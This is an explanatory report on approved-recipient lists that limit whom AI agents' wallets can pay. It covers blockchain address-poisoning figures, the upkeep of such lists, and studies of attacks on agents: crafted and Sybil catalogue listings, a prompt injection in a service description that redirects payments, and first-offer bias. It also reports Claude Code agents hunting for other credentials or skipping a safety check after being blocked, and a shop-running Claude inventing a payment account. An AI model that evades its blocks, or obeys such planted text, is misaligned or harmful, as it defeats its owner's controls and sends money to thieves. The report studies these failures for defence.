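The researchers searched two blockchains, Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain (BSC), from July 2022 to June 2024. They found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses, and 6,633 payments to the thieves, worth at least $83.8 million in total. About one attempt in 41,000 succeeded, taking around $12,600 on average. An attempt on Ethereum costs about a dollar, and the figures in Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* imply that attackers spent roughly $17 million on transfers there to take $79.3 million. An attempt on BSC costs about a cent, and attackers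 made 14 times as many there but took only $4.5 million.

Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, found larger losses, about $166 million across 4,209 payments between November 2022 and May 2025. They studied only Ethereum, but they covered a longer period and included ETH and the 100 largest tokens, while Tsuchiya and colleagues started from payments in the main stablecoins. One payment in May 2024, made in a token that tracks Bitcoin, accounts for about $70 million of the total.

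In December 2025, another user lost almost $50 million in USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. The user had first sent a test payment of 50 USDT to the correct wallet, according to ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack* (2025). Minutes later, he copied an address from his history for the main payment of 49,999,950 USDT. It was not the address he had tested but a lookalike, which the thief had planted there with a transfer of 0.005 USDT. The thief exchanged the USDT for other tokens within 30 minutes, according to DL News's *Scammer swipes nearly $50 million from user in painful crypto poisoning attack* (2025), leaving Tether little time to freeze it.

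These attacks exploit people's habit of copying from a shortened list, but software can make the same mistake. An agent told to "pay the same supplier as last time" might look up the wallet's history and take the most recent address that seems to fit. Whether an approved-recipient list stops the payment depends on where the false address ends up:

| What happens to the lookalike | Result |
|---|---|
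| The agent copies it from the history into a payment | The engine refuses: the full address isn't on the list |
| An employee copies it from the history into a new entry | The engine allows the payment |
| Software automatically approves every address the wallet has paid before | The engine allows the payment |

The risk in the last row particularly affects a company that builds its first list from past payments. According to Dau and colleagues, about 80% of the poisoning transfers that used genuine tokens appeared to come from the victim, so a program that collected past recipients would also collect the lookalike addresses. Excluding zero-value transfers and transfers of unknown tokens would remove most of these addresses, but getting each address directly from the seller is safer.

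The list software can also warn about near matches. Dau and colleagues treated two addresses as suspiciously similar if they shared at least their first three and last three characters. About one in 17 million random pairs of addresses matches that closely. On a list of 500 sellers, a legitimate new address would trigger a false alarm about once in 34,000 additions, which is rare enough for the software to block every near match until somebody investigates.

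### Review, expiry and removal

An entry can become unsafe without anyone editing it. For example, a seller may close and let its domain lapse, and a thief can then register the domain and answer the agent's requests. At each review, the reviewer should check that the business still exists, the same party still controls the domain, the telephone number works and the cap still suits what the agent buys. The reviewer should also remove sellers the agent no longer uses, since those entries add risk without benefit.

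An expiry date prevents an entry from staying approved indefinitely because someone forgot to review it. If nobody renews the entry by that date, the engine starts refusing payments to the recipient. A refused payment to a hosting company could take a server offline, so the software should send a reminder well before the expiry date, and critical suppliers should have longer terms.

One person should be able to remove an entry with immediate effect, because a mistaken removal is usually easy to reverse. Privy lets an owner update a list while the policy that uses it stays active, which avoids the unprotected gap in Circle's reset procedure. If a company keeps its main supplier list elsewhere and copies it to the wallet on a schedule, an urgent removal also has to be made directly in the wallet. Otherwise, the agent can keep paying a compromised seller until the next scheduled copy.

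Deleting an entry doesn't cancel permissions the agent has already given. The owner also has to cancel any token approvals and revoke any card tokens issued for that seller. A signed AP2 mandate still covers the seller until it expires, and a signed x402 payment stays valid until its time window ends.

The company should record each removal and the reason for it. Otherwise, the agent may propose the same seller as new a month later, and an employee who never heard about the problem may approve it.

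## Why research agents keep meeting unlisted sellers

An approved-recipient list suits an agent that pays the same suppliers every month, but it suits a research agent less well, because that agent's job includes finding sources its owner has never heard of.

Suppose a consulting firm asks its agent for a report on the European heat pump market. The firm has approved 12 data sellers, but the agent's search turns up three useful sources that are not among them:

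| Source | Price | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset of monthly sales by country | 8 USDC | Figures up to last month |
| A trade magazine article behind a paywall | 0.25 USDC | Reasons for a fall in German sales |
| An interface (API) that other software can query for retail prices | 0.01 USDC per query | Today's prices for any model |

The wallet's policy engine blocks all three payments. Offers like these may soon be common. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a plan by Cloudflare, an internet hosting company, to let its customers charge for any web page, dataset, API or agent tool over x402. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*.

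### After the refusal

The agent could stop and report that it can't finish. If it was working overnight, the work waits until morning, when an employee has to buy the dataset. But no money has gone to an unlisted seller, and the firm knows what went wrong.

The agent could also use a worse source, such as a free press release with last year's totals, but the firm may then advise a client using old figures. Saltzer and Schroeder favored refusing by default partly because somebody soon notices a mistaken refusal, but nobody may notice if the agent finishes the report with a substitute. The payment tool should therefore record each refusal, and the firm's software should attach that record to the finished report.

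If the agent asks for approval, it has to wait while an employee checks the seller. A $10 review is reasonable for the dataset if the firm will buy it every month, since the review adds about a tenth to the first year's cost of $96. The firm needs the article only once, so the review would cost 40 times as much as the article.

An approved intermediary might sell the same material. Press Gazette reports that Cloudflare is testing a scheme in which the search company You.com lets agents pay for individual pieces of premium content. If You.com were on the firm's list and the magazine took part, the agent could get the article without the firm adding the magazine to its list. But the intermediary may add a markup and can only sell what its publishers supply. The firm also has to trust the intermediary's choice of publishers, as it would with an approved marketplace.

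The agent may also look for a way around the rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. After an authentication error, one agent searched configuration files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with a setting that skipped the check. Neither case involved a payment, but a research agent that can read a file containing a company card number might similarly use the card when its wallet refuses a purchase.

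When Claude Code's newer "auto mode" refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without evading the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person. A payment tool could do the same and also name approved sellers that offer similar data.

### Where agents find paid sources

An agent finds many paid sources through ordinary web search. They look like any other search result, and the agent learns the price only when it opens the page. In a pay-per-crawl scheme, a website charges AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, for each page they retrieve. Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* explains that the site returns code 402 and a price unless the crawler has already offered to pay. Cloudflare is the merchant of record, the business that formally makes the sale, so one approved entry for Cloudflare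 could cover every site in the scheme, as with a marketplace.

These schemes are at an early stage. Pay Per Crawl has a minimum price of $0.001 and has been in private beta since 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*. The gateway that Lohe describes had entered a closed beta by October 2026, as Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*. In Search Engine Journal's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, a website owner who tested the idea independently received five payments on 15 September. All five came from the owner's own agents and used test tokens with no monetary value, so the test showed that the payment process works but not that there is demand.

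Google and Microsoft have other arrangements, in which publishers earn money when the companies' AI services use their content. In Google's pilot, Google decides whether a page contributed significantly to an answer and pays the publisher itself. The user's agent doesn't need a payment address for the publisher, so it doesn't matter whether the publisher is on the agent's approved list.

An agent can also search a catalogue. The largest described here is the Bazaar, which Coinbase runs for x402 services. According to Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)*, software can search it without an account or a key. The agent sends a plain-language query, such as "heat pump sales by country", and can add a maximum price. It gets at most 20 results, which Coinbase ranks by relevance, the quality of the description, and how many calls and different payers each service has had recently.

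Sellers can list a service in the Bazaar without applying. Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK* tells them to add a description to the service and complete one paid call through Coinbase's facilitator. The listing then appears within about 15 minutes. Coinbase checks that the service is reachable and that it quotes a price, and rejects descriptions that could work as instructions to an agent. None of the checks Coinbase describes establishes who owns the business.

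Some catalogues are more selective. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic.Market* describes a public directory with thousands of Bazaar services, 70 of them curated. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Opens Services Marketplace for Agentic Commerce* reports that the curated services appear above the rest. Circle reviews every listing in its marketplace by hand, according to its *How-to*, but plans to automate submissions.

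A developer can connect an agent to a catalogue in a few steps. The Amazon Web Services guide *Coinbase Bazaar via AgentCore Gateway* shows how to give an agent access to more than 10,000 paid tools through one connection. The connection lets the agent find the tools, but it doesn't add their sellers to the agent's approved list. If that list has 12 sellers, many of the agent's payments will be refused.

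Another agent may also recommend a seller. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a service that finds agents and paid services across several registries, including the Bazaar, Fetch.ai and ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registering agents. So a recommendation may come from a catalogue the owner has never looked at.

New sellers can appear quickly in any of these places. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) notes that anyone can set up an x402 server without permission and that language models make the programming easy enough for an agent to do. Some of these sellers will be malicious, and the malicious ones can write their listings to attract agents.

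The owner can avoid some refusals by giving the agent a catalogue of what it is allowed to buy. The Bazaar lets software look up every active service that takes payment at a particular address. The consulting firm could run this search for each approved seller that uses x402 and have the agent check the results first. This would prevent refusals when an approved seller offers the data, but wouldn't help when only a new seller has it.

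### Listings, sellers and demand

A snapshot of the catalogue from April 2026 suggests that a short list could cover most of the market. Li and colleagues counted 13,760 endpoints, the web addresses at which a service answers requests, on 420 domains. Nine domains had 87.8% of the endpoints, and one of them had 77.5%. An owner who approved only those nine would have covered about 12,080 endpoints and left out about 1,680, which were spread across the other 411 domains at roughly four each.

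A seller can create thousands of endpoints without having any customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the Bazaar's listings with payments recorded on the blockchain. In June 2026, the catalogue had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they shared only 811 payment addresses. Two sellers had produced 77.48% of the listings from templates. Together they had earned roughly $2,234 since they started, or about 11 cents per listing. An owner who chose sellers by their number of listings would have approved these two first.

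Payments give a better picture than listings, though still an unreliable one:

| Bazaar services on Base, June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings | 25,163 |
| Payment addresses | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had earned at least $10 | 249 |

Among the 624 addresses that had received any payments, the median had earned $3.96 in its lifetime. At $10 per review, the firm could check the 249 higher earners once for $2,490. But wash trades can inflate these earnings. Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of x402 payments on Base went from an address to itself or to another address in the same linked group. Many of the highest-earning sellers in the catalogue belonged to such groups, so some of the reviews would go to sellers with few real customers.

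Popularity is also a poor guide to what a research agent needs. For example, monthly figures on Polish heat pump sales might be available only from a single seller that has had three customers. Coinbase limits how many search results can come from one domain, so the results contain a wider mix of sellers than the catalogue's totals suggest. A list of nine domains might therefore cover most of the catalogue but only a few of the 20 results the agent sees.

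The catalogue changes quickly too. Li and colleagues counted 420 domains in April, and Ling and colleagues found 910 hosts in June. The figures aren't comparable because a domain can contain several hosts, but a list drawn up in April would probably have missed many of the sellers available two months later. When Ling and colleagues sent a single request to each of the 910 hosts, only 474 replied with a price. Coinbase now removes any service that goes 30 days without a payment, so the catalogue may since have lost some unused listings.

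### The cost of reviewing every seller

The firm could keep its list strict and review every seller its agents propose. Suppose it has 40 research agents, and each proposes three new sellers a day. An employee who costs the firm $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each:

| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Staff time | 120 × 10 minutes = 20 hours |
| Cost of reviews | 120 × $10 = $1,200 |
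| Cost of the purchases, at $0.01 each | 120 × $0.01 = $1.20 |

The firm would need two and a half full-time employees, and the reviews would cost $300,000 across 250 working days, 1,000 times as much as the purchases. A ten-minute review is also a light check. The half-hour check described earlier would take 60 staff hours a day.

These figures are illustrative and could be lower. If the agents share one list and a third of their proposals are duplicates, the firm has 80 sellers a day to review instead of 120. The cost of a review also matters less if an agent keeps using the seller. Over 1,000 queries at one cent each, a $10 review raises the average cost per query to two cents, which the firm may accept.

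The price of a purchase is also a poor measure of its value. A one-cent query may supply the figure that a $5,000 report depends on, and in that case a $10 review and a short delay are worthwhile. But the agent often can't tell how useful a source is until it has paid for it, so the firm would have to review many sellers whose data turned out to be worthless. That is one reason to consider letting agents pay new sellers up to a small cap.

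### Broad entries, bulk approval and old exceptions

A firm that can't spend 20 hours a day on reviews may loosen its list, for example by approving a whole marketplace, payment intermediary or catalogue instead of individual sellers. An entry for the whole Bazaar would remove most of the refusals. It would also approve any seller that had passed Coinbase's automatic checks and completed one paid call, which the seller can arrange itself.

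Another way is to approve proposals in bulk. An employee who finds 120 proposals in the queue may look closely at the first few and select "approve all" for the rest. The firm's records would then show 120 approved sellers, each with an approver's name and a date, although nobody had examined most of them.

Exceptions also tend to stay on the list. An employee may approve the magazine for one article and forget to remove it when the report is finished. If the firm approved all 120 proposals each day and removed none, it would exceed the 500-address limit of Solana's service on the fifth day and have 30,000 entries after a year of working days. An expiry date on every one-time approval would prevent this.

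### How carefully people approve requests

Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. The company's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and they described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

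Users' settings also show how exceptions can accumulate. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

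None of this measures how people approve payments. A payment request shows a price and a recipient, so people may read it more carefully than a request to run a command, which may look like a routine technical step. They may also read it less carefully if the price is one cent. A finance employee whose job is to check suppliers may review requests differently from a programmer whose work they interrupt. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no projects of their own at risk. The results therefore don't show that a finance department would catch 13.6% of malicious sellers. Anthropic also published the newer figures to explain why it was making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

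Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans it submitted for approval. They may have examined plans more carefully, or the plans may have given them more to disagree with. If care explains part of the difference, the firm would do better to have an employee approve one research plan, with its budget and proposed sources, than a series of separate payments. The agent can't name every source before it starts, so it would still have to request approval for some payments later.

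### The effect on new sellers

Recipient lists favour established sellers even if nobody intends them to. A $10 review makes sense for a seller with a long record and many expected purchases, but less often for one with neither. Without a review, a new seller makes few sales, so its record stays short.

The Bazaar's rules can make this worse. Coinbase ranks new services cautiously until they have been used for a while. If most buyers had closed lists, a new seller would receive few payments, rank low in searches and be found by fewer agents that might propose it for approval. After 30 days without a payment, it would disappear from the catalogue.

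The documentation for AP2, Google's payment protocol, also warns that without a common standard, retailers and payment companies will build separate closed systems. A user's agent might then work with only a limited set of merchants, and the cost of connecting to several systems would be a serious barrier for small and medium-sized businesses. It proposes an open protocol that any merchant can use.

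An open protocol would make connecting easier, but a buyer could still refuse to pay a merchant it didn't know. Under AP2's first version, trust would initially depend on "manually curated allow lists" of approved agents. The shopping agent's provider could also decide which merchants the agent can safely support, either through existing connections or by finding merchants as it goes. A small merchant might therefore fully support the protocol and still make no sales through an agent whose provider had not accepted it.

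Buyers and banks can answer that they bear the losses, because an x402 payment is usually final and a bank may have to cover a disputed card purchase. AP2's designers accept part of this argument, since they say banks may hesitate to approve agents' payments while liability is unclear. A newcomer gains from an open market without paying for other newcomers' frauds, so it is reasonable for the parties at risk to decide whom they will pay.

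However, a closed list can also cost the buyer money. Suppose the firm buys 100 credit reports a year from an approved seller at 5 USDC each, and a new seller offers reports of the same quality for 1 USDC. Switching would save $400 a year, far more than the $10 cost of reviewing the new seller. A firm that considers new sellers only when an approved one fails would miss this saving. The firm therefore has good reason to look for alternatives wherever it spends the most, even if it keeps a closed list for everything else.

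It is hard to say how much business new sellers lose because of recipient lists. Ling and colleagues found that sellers in the Bazaar had a median lifetime revenue of $3.96, which shows that most had hardly any customers. Lists may have kept some buyers away, but it is at least as likely that few people wanted what they sold.

Buyers could reduce the cost of admitting new sellers by sharing reviews. If 1,000 buyers split the cost of a $10 review, each would pay one cent. A catalogue that checks its sellers by hand, as Circle's does, could provide these reviews. But its operator would then decide which sellers could reach those buyers, and a small merchant it wrongly rejected would lose 1,000 potential customers at once.

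## How malicious sellers get an agent to choose them

When an agent looks for a new seller, it reads names and descriptions that the sellers wrote themselves, and a malicious seller can write them to attract agents. The seller doesn't need to steal a key or gain access to the wallet. If the agent chooses that seller and the wallet allows the payment, the payment has a valid signature, like that of any other purchase.

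Some attacks get the agent to choose the wrong seller. In others, the agent finds a suitable service but sends the payment to a thief's address. A recipient list can stop both, although the agent may then fail to finish its task.

### Crafted listings in an x402 catalogue

Li and colleagues measured how often a model would choose an attacker's x402 service over its competitors. They used a public list of x402 services to imitate the search in Coinbase's live catalogue, the Bazaar, rather than planting fake services there. When a model searched for weather data, for example, the imitation compared the query with each service's name, description and tags, used a trust score to break ties, and returned up to ten matches. The model then picked one.

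The test covered three models (MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 12 categories, with 15 requests in each category. In the first experiment, the researchers added one malicious service per category, with a name and description written to look more relevant than its competitors'. This produced 540 decisions. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the malicious service in 71.8% of its decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4% and Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8%. With no more than 180 decisions per model, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test doesn't show that any model is safer than the others.

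The second experiment used Sybil listings, several fake sellers run by one attacker. Each had its own web domain and realistic details. The researchers added one, three or five of them to each category and recorded another 1,620 decisions. These are the averages across the three models:

| Category | One fake seller | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document generation | 63% | 73% | 93% |
| Weather | 44% | 75% | 77% |
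| Compliance | 0% | 7% | 41% |
| Crypto | 7% | 19% | 16% |
| All 12 categories | 27.5% | 48.7% | 60.2% |

The fakes did worst in categories where they had many honest competitors, such as crypto. Each model made at most 15 choices per cell, so small differences, such as the fall from 19% to 16% in crypto, are probably due to chance.

Part of the Sybil effect comes from the number of fake listings. If five of the ten services on a shortlist belong to the attacker, a model choosing at random would pick one of them half the time. In a category with only three honest services, it would pick a single newcomer a quarter of the time. One realistic fake was chosen 27.5% of the time, which may be close to the rate for any plausible new seller. The wording of the crafted listing seems to matter more than the number of fakes, because one such listing was chosen more often than five ordinary-looking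 fakes together.

The live Bazaar might give different results. Its ranking also counts recent calls and different payers, so a new fake would start lower unless the attacker bought from it to raise its rank. Coinbase also rejects descriptions that could work as instructions to an agent, which might block some crafted listings. It limits results from any one domain, but that wouldn't stop Sybil listings that each have their own domain. Li and colleagues put the attacker's direct blockchain cost at about zero, not counting hosting and domains.

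The models in this test only chose a service and made no payments. A recipient list would have blocked payments to the planted services, because they were new and their addresses wouldn't have been on it. However, if the agent chose an attacker's service in 70% of its searches in a category, the wallet would refuse at least 70% of its purchases there, unless the software removed unapproved sellers from the search results first. If the agent also proposes sellers for approval, the same crafted listings could fill the reviewer's queue.

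### A service description that changes the payee

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) describes an attack in which the text of a listing changes where the agent sends the money. Louck examined three systems: CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and lets them hire others; uAgents, Fetch.ai's software for building agents; and Google's AP2. The paper lists 33 security flaws in them, including one that combines three others.

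The attack on the payee uses a flaw in CoralOS, which downloads descriptions of available services from a marketplace without checking a signature. An attacker who controls the marketplace's server, or can redirect its traffic to their own, can change a description. In Louck's example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip, and the agent looks for a payment service. The altered description includes a false rule that payments must go through a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. This is prompt injection, and it is harder to carry out than the x402 attack, which needs only an ordinary listing.

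CoralOS delivers the false description whichever model the agent uses, but the attack works only if the model acts on it. Louck tested eight models with three versions of the text, which presented the instruction as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Each model received each version 20 times at each of three temperatures (a setting for how much its answers vary), for 180 trials per model. A simple program recorded which address the agent selected, so a model that quoted the attacker's address but refused to use it counted as refusing.

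| Model | Trials in which it chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The models that resisted gave different reasons. Sonnet 4.6 identified a prompt injection, and Llama suspected fraud. When GPT-4o refused, it cited policy.

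Louck attributes the differences to alignment training, the part of a model's training meant to make it behave safely, rather than size. Claude 3 Haiku fits this explanation because it is a small, cheap model that never complied. But the study compared finished products and didn't vary their training, and size may still play a part. Neither of Anthropic's two models ever complied, but OpenAI's GPT-4o complied less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never complied while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash always did.

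A score of 0% also doesn't prove that a model is safe. With no successes in 180 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, and the 180 trials were repetitions of only nine combinations of text and temperature. A real attacker could keep rewriting the text until a model accepted it. Louck's published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the success rates for the three versions of the text are 48% to 56%, but the eight models' results average only about 47%. This doesn't affect the contrast between the models that nearly always complied and those that never did.

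A recipient list would have stopped this payment, because the attacker's address wouldn't have been on it and the description's wording doesn't affect the check. Louck describes a list of permitted payment destinations as an additional protection and notes that none of the three platforms imposes one by default.

CoralOS can hold a payment in escrow on the Solana blockchain until the conditions for its release are met. The escrow program's address doesn't show who will receive the money, so the wallet has to check the final recipient, as it must with other contracts that pass money on.

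### When the model makes no mistake

In another attack on CoralOS, the model can't notice anything wrong because ordinary software makes the error. When CoralOS hires an agent from a remote server, it requests a payment address from that server and uses whatever comes back. Louck ran this part of CoralOS against a hostile server, and CoralOS accepted the attacker's address as the escrow's beneficiary. A better model wouldn't help, but a recipient list would if it checked the beneficiary.

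A list offers less protection against a flaw Louck found in uAgents. The software looks up other agents' web addresses in a central registry and accepts the answer without checking it. In the test, a false registry supplied the attacker's address, and the agent sent a message containing a mock payment credential there. The agent hadn't tried to pay anyone, so a recipient list would have had nothing to check. The attacker could have used a full card number elsewhere, but a card token that only one seller can charge would have been much less useful.

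Louck also reports, based on reading the code rather than on a live attack, that AP2's specification leaves payee restrictions unenforced. An owner who relies on AP2's list of allowed payees should test that the credential provider refuses a payment to a shop that isn't on it.

No real money moved in any of these tests. The redirected escrow payment did not result in a blockchain transfer because the service that hands out test currency had limited the number of requests. Louck notified the three companies on 6 July 2026. Google's bug-reward programme declined the AP2 reports, and responses from the other two companies were still pending when the paper appeared three weeks later.

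Louck's defence is a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses. Among other checks, it requires a signature on each response from a marketplace. It blocked the altered CoralOS description. However, a signature shows only that the text came from the marketplace. If a dishonest seller joined in the normal way and the marketplace signed its listing without reading it, the false payment rule would carry a valid signature.

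### Fast offers and long lists of results

An earlier experiment shows that a seller can gain an advantage without deceiving anyone. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or contractors, and all the data was artificial. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

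Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average. A customer who paid $9 for it at a suitable restaurant would gain $11 ($20 minus $9). If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the meal would be worth nothing and the customer would lose $9.

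When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

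Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A malicious seller could exploit this by answering first with an ordinary-looking offer that contains no suspicious text for a filter to block. An owner can reduce the effect by having the software collect offers for a fixed time and show them to the model together, in random order.

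The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, including false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections of two strengths. They report weaknesses across the models they tested.

A recipient list would have stopped payments to businesses that weren't on it, but an agent could still have accepted a poor first offer from an approved restaurant, or ordered there when the restaurant lacked what the customer wanted. A list might also improve the agent's choices if the software applied it to the search results, because the agent would have fewer options to compare, which tended to help in this experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the short lists in the experiment contained the search engine's top results, not sellers that somebody had checked.

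These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Louck's results show that models can differ widely under the same attack. Newer models may well be better at spotting false payment instructions. They are less certain to resist a fast offer or an attractive description, because the owner asked the agent to choose a seller that sounds good. The three models in the x402 test came from different companies, and all chose the crafted listing about 70% of the time.

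### Agents that find their own suppliers

An agent that buys repeatedly can also meet a supplier that behaves well at first and cheats later. Vending-Bench 2, a test of AI agents by Andon Labs, comes closer to this situation than a test with a single choice from a catalogue. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and has to find and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Its score is the money it has at the end.

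That score also depends on the model's pricing and stock decisions, so it doesn't measure how often the model paid a dishonest supplier or how much it lost that way. A fixed recipient list would block payments to suppliers the owner hadn't approved, but it would also remove much of the task, because the agent is supposed to find its own suppliers. A cap on the first order from each new supplier would suit this kind of agent better.

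In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Many of its mistakes were in selling. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss. A recipient list wouldn't prevent either mistake. For a time, the model also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A list on the agent's wallet wouldn't block these payments, because the customers send them. To prevent this, the owner would need to store the shop's account details in ordinary software and have that software write the payment instructions.

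### The fake Russell & Bromley shops

Fake sellers have also appeared in ChatGPT's answers. Ask Silver, a UK service that checks websites for signs of fraud, found that ChatGPT was citing copies of Russell & Bromley's and Dunelm's websites when people asked for shopping recommendations, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Russell & Bromley sold shoes and bags, and Dunelm sells home furnishings.

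Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags. The answer listed products and prices, but several of the sources it cited were fraudulent. According to TechSpot, the fake shops accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. Futurism suggests that shoppers who ask such a specific question might be less careful, because they would expect the answer to come from the brand's own site.

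Russell & Bromley had no official site after it went into administration, a UK insolvency procedure, in January 2026 and the retailer Next took it over. Chris Jones, the payments consultant whose views Vorniceanu reports, says this left shoppers and AI systems with nothing to compare the copies against. The lack of an official site can't be the whole explanation, because the fraudsters also copied Dunelm, which has one.

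*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement from the UK consumer-protection body National Trading Standards, identifies five fake web addresses, four for Russell & Bromley and one for Dunelm. It says the fake sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It doesn't say how many visitors bought anything or how much they lost.

The statement calls this "poisoning" and refers to research on planting malicious documents in a model's training data, but it contains no evidence that the fraudsters did so. A chatbot that searches the web can cite pages that were never in its training data, so the fake shops may only have needed to appear in its search results. An agent whose model was trained only on clean data could therefore still find a fake shop that opened yesterday. Jones also cites the security firm Huntress, which reported in March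 2026 that scammers were creating pages specifically for AI tools to cite.

A later test by Podqi suggests that this wasn't an isolated case. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

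Assuming each chatbot gave the same number of answers, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. "Risky" sites included shops that sold knock-offs as well as those that impersonated real or defunct retailers, so these figures don't show how often a buyer would receive nothing. Smaller brands were the most affected, and questions about regional websites were more likely than others to bring up risky sites.

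### From a recommendation to a payment

In the Russell & Bromley case, ChatGPT recommended the fake shops, but people made the payments. Jones says shoppers who followed the links lost money, but the reports don't describe an agent completing a purchase from any of the shops. To do so, an agent would have had to fill in the order, provide a means of payment and get past any limits its owner had set.

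When an agent buys something, there may be no person to notice something wrong at the checkout. Jones argues that somebody who finds a shop through a search engine considers its domain name, its reviews and how familiar the brand is, while an agent acting alone doesn't. This is true of an agent that has no instructions to check. But software can make some of these checks before every purchase, including quick ones that a person would rush. For example, it could look up when the domain was registered or search for mentions of the shop on other websites. A shopper writing in Tom's Guide treats it as a warning sign if a shop turns up only in an AI assistant's answers, and an agent could apply the same rule.

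Whether a recipient list would have stopped an agent from paying one of the fake shops depends on how the list identified the real one:

| The owner's list contains | Result at a fake Russell & Bromley shop |
|---|---|
| Next's merchant number | Refused, if the issuer matches the number |
| The name "Russell & Bromley" | Possibly allowed, if the fake shop accepts payments under that name |
| A marketplace where the fake shop has an account | Allowed, if the list doesn't identify individual sellers |

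Even in the first case, a thief could steal the card details. If the agent typed a full card number into the fake checkout, the issuer might refuse the first charge, but the thief could then try the number at other shops, including any that the owner had approved. The owner can reduce this risk by giving the agent a token or virtual card locked in advance to the real merchant.

According to Jones, American Express covers erroneous purchases made by registered agents. He doesn't say whether this includes purchases where the agent ordered exactly what its user wanted, but from a fraudulent shop.

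### What selection rates say about real losses

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 searches for paid data in a month, and a crafted malicious listing appears in 1% of them. If the agents choose it 70% of the time, they try to pay the attacker 70 times. At four cents per payment, the recent average on x402, the company would lose $2.80. If the attacker asked for $20 each time and the wallet allowed it, the loss would be $1,400.

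The x402 experiment measured only the 70%. The researchers planted malicious services in every category they tested, so their results don't show how often an agent would encounter a malicious service in normal use. The 1% is a guess. If it were 10%, both losses would be ten times as large. The amount lost per payment depends mostly on how much the attacker dares to charge and on the owner's cap.

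Podqi's test is better evidence on how often fake sellers appear, but it covered consumer brands, not paid data. Multiplying its 4% to 15% by the 70% from the x402 test would be a mistake, because Podqi counted answers that showed a risky site, whether or not the chatbot recommended it, while Li and colleagues counted choices from a catalogue in which the attacker had written a listing for each category.

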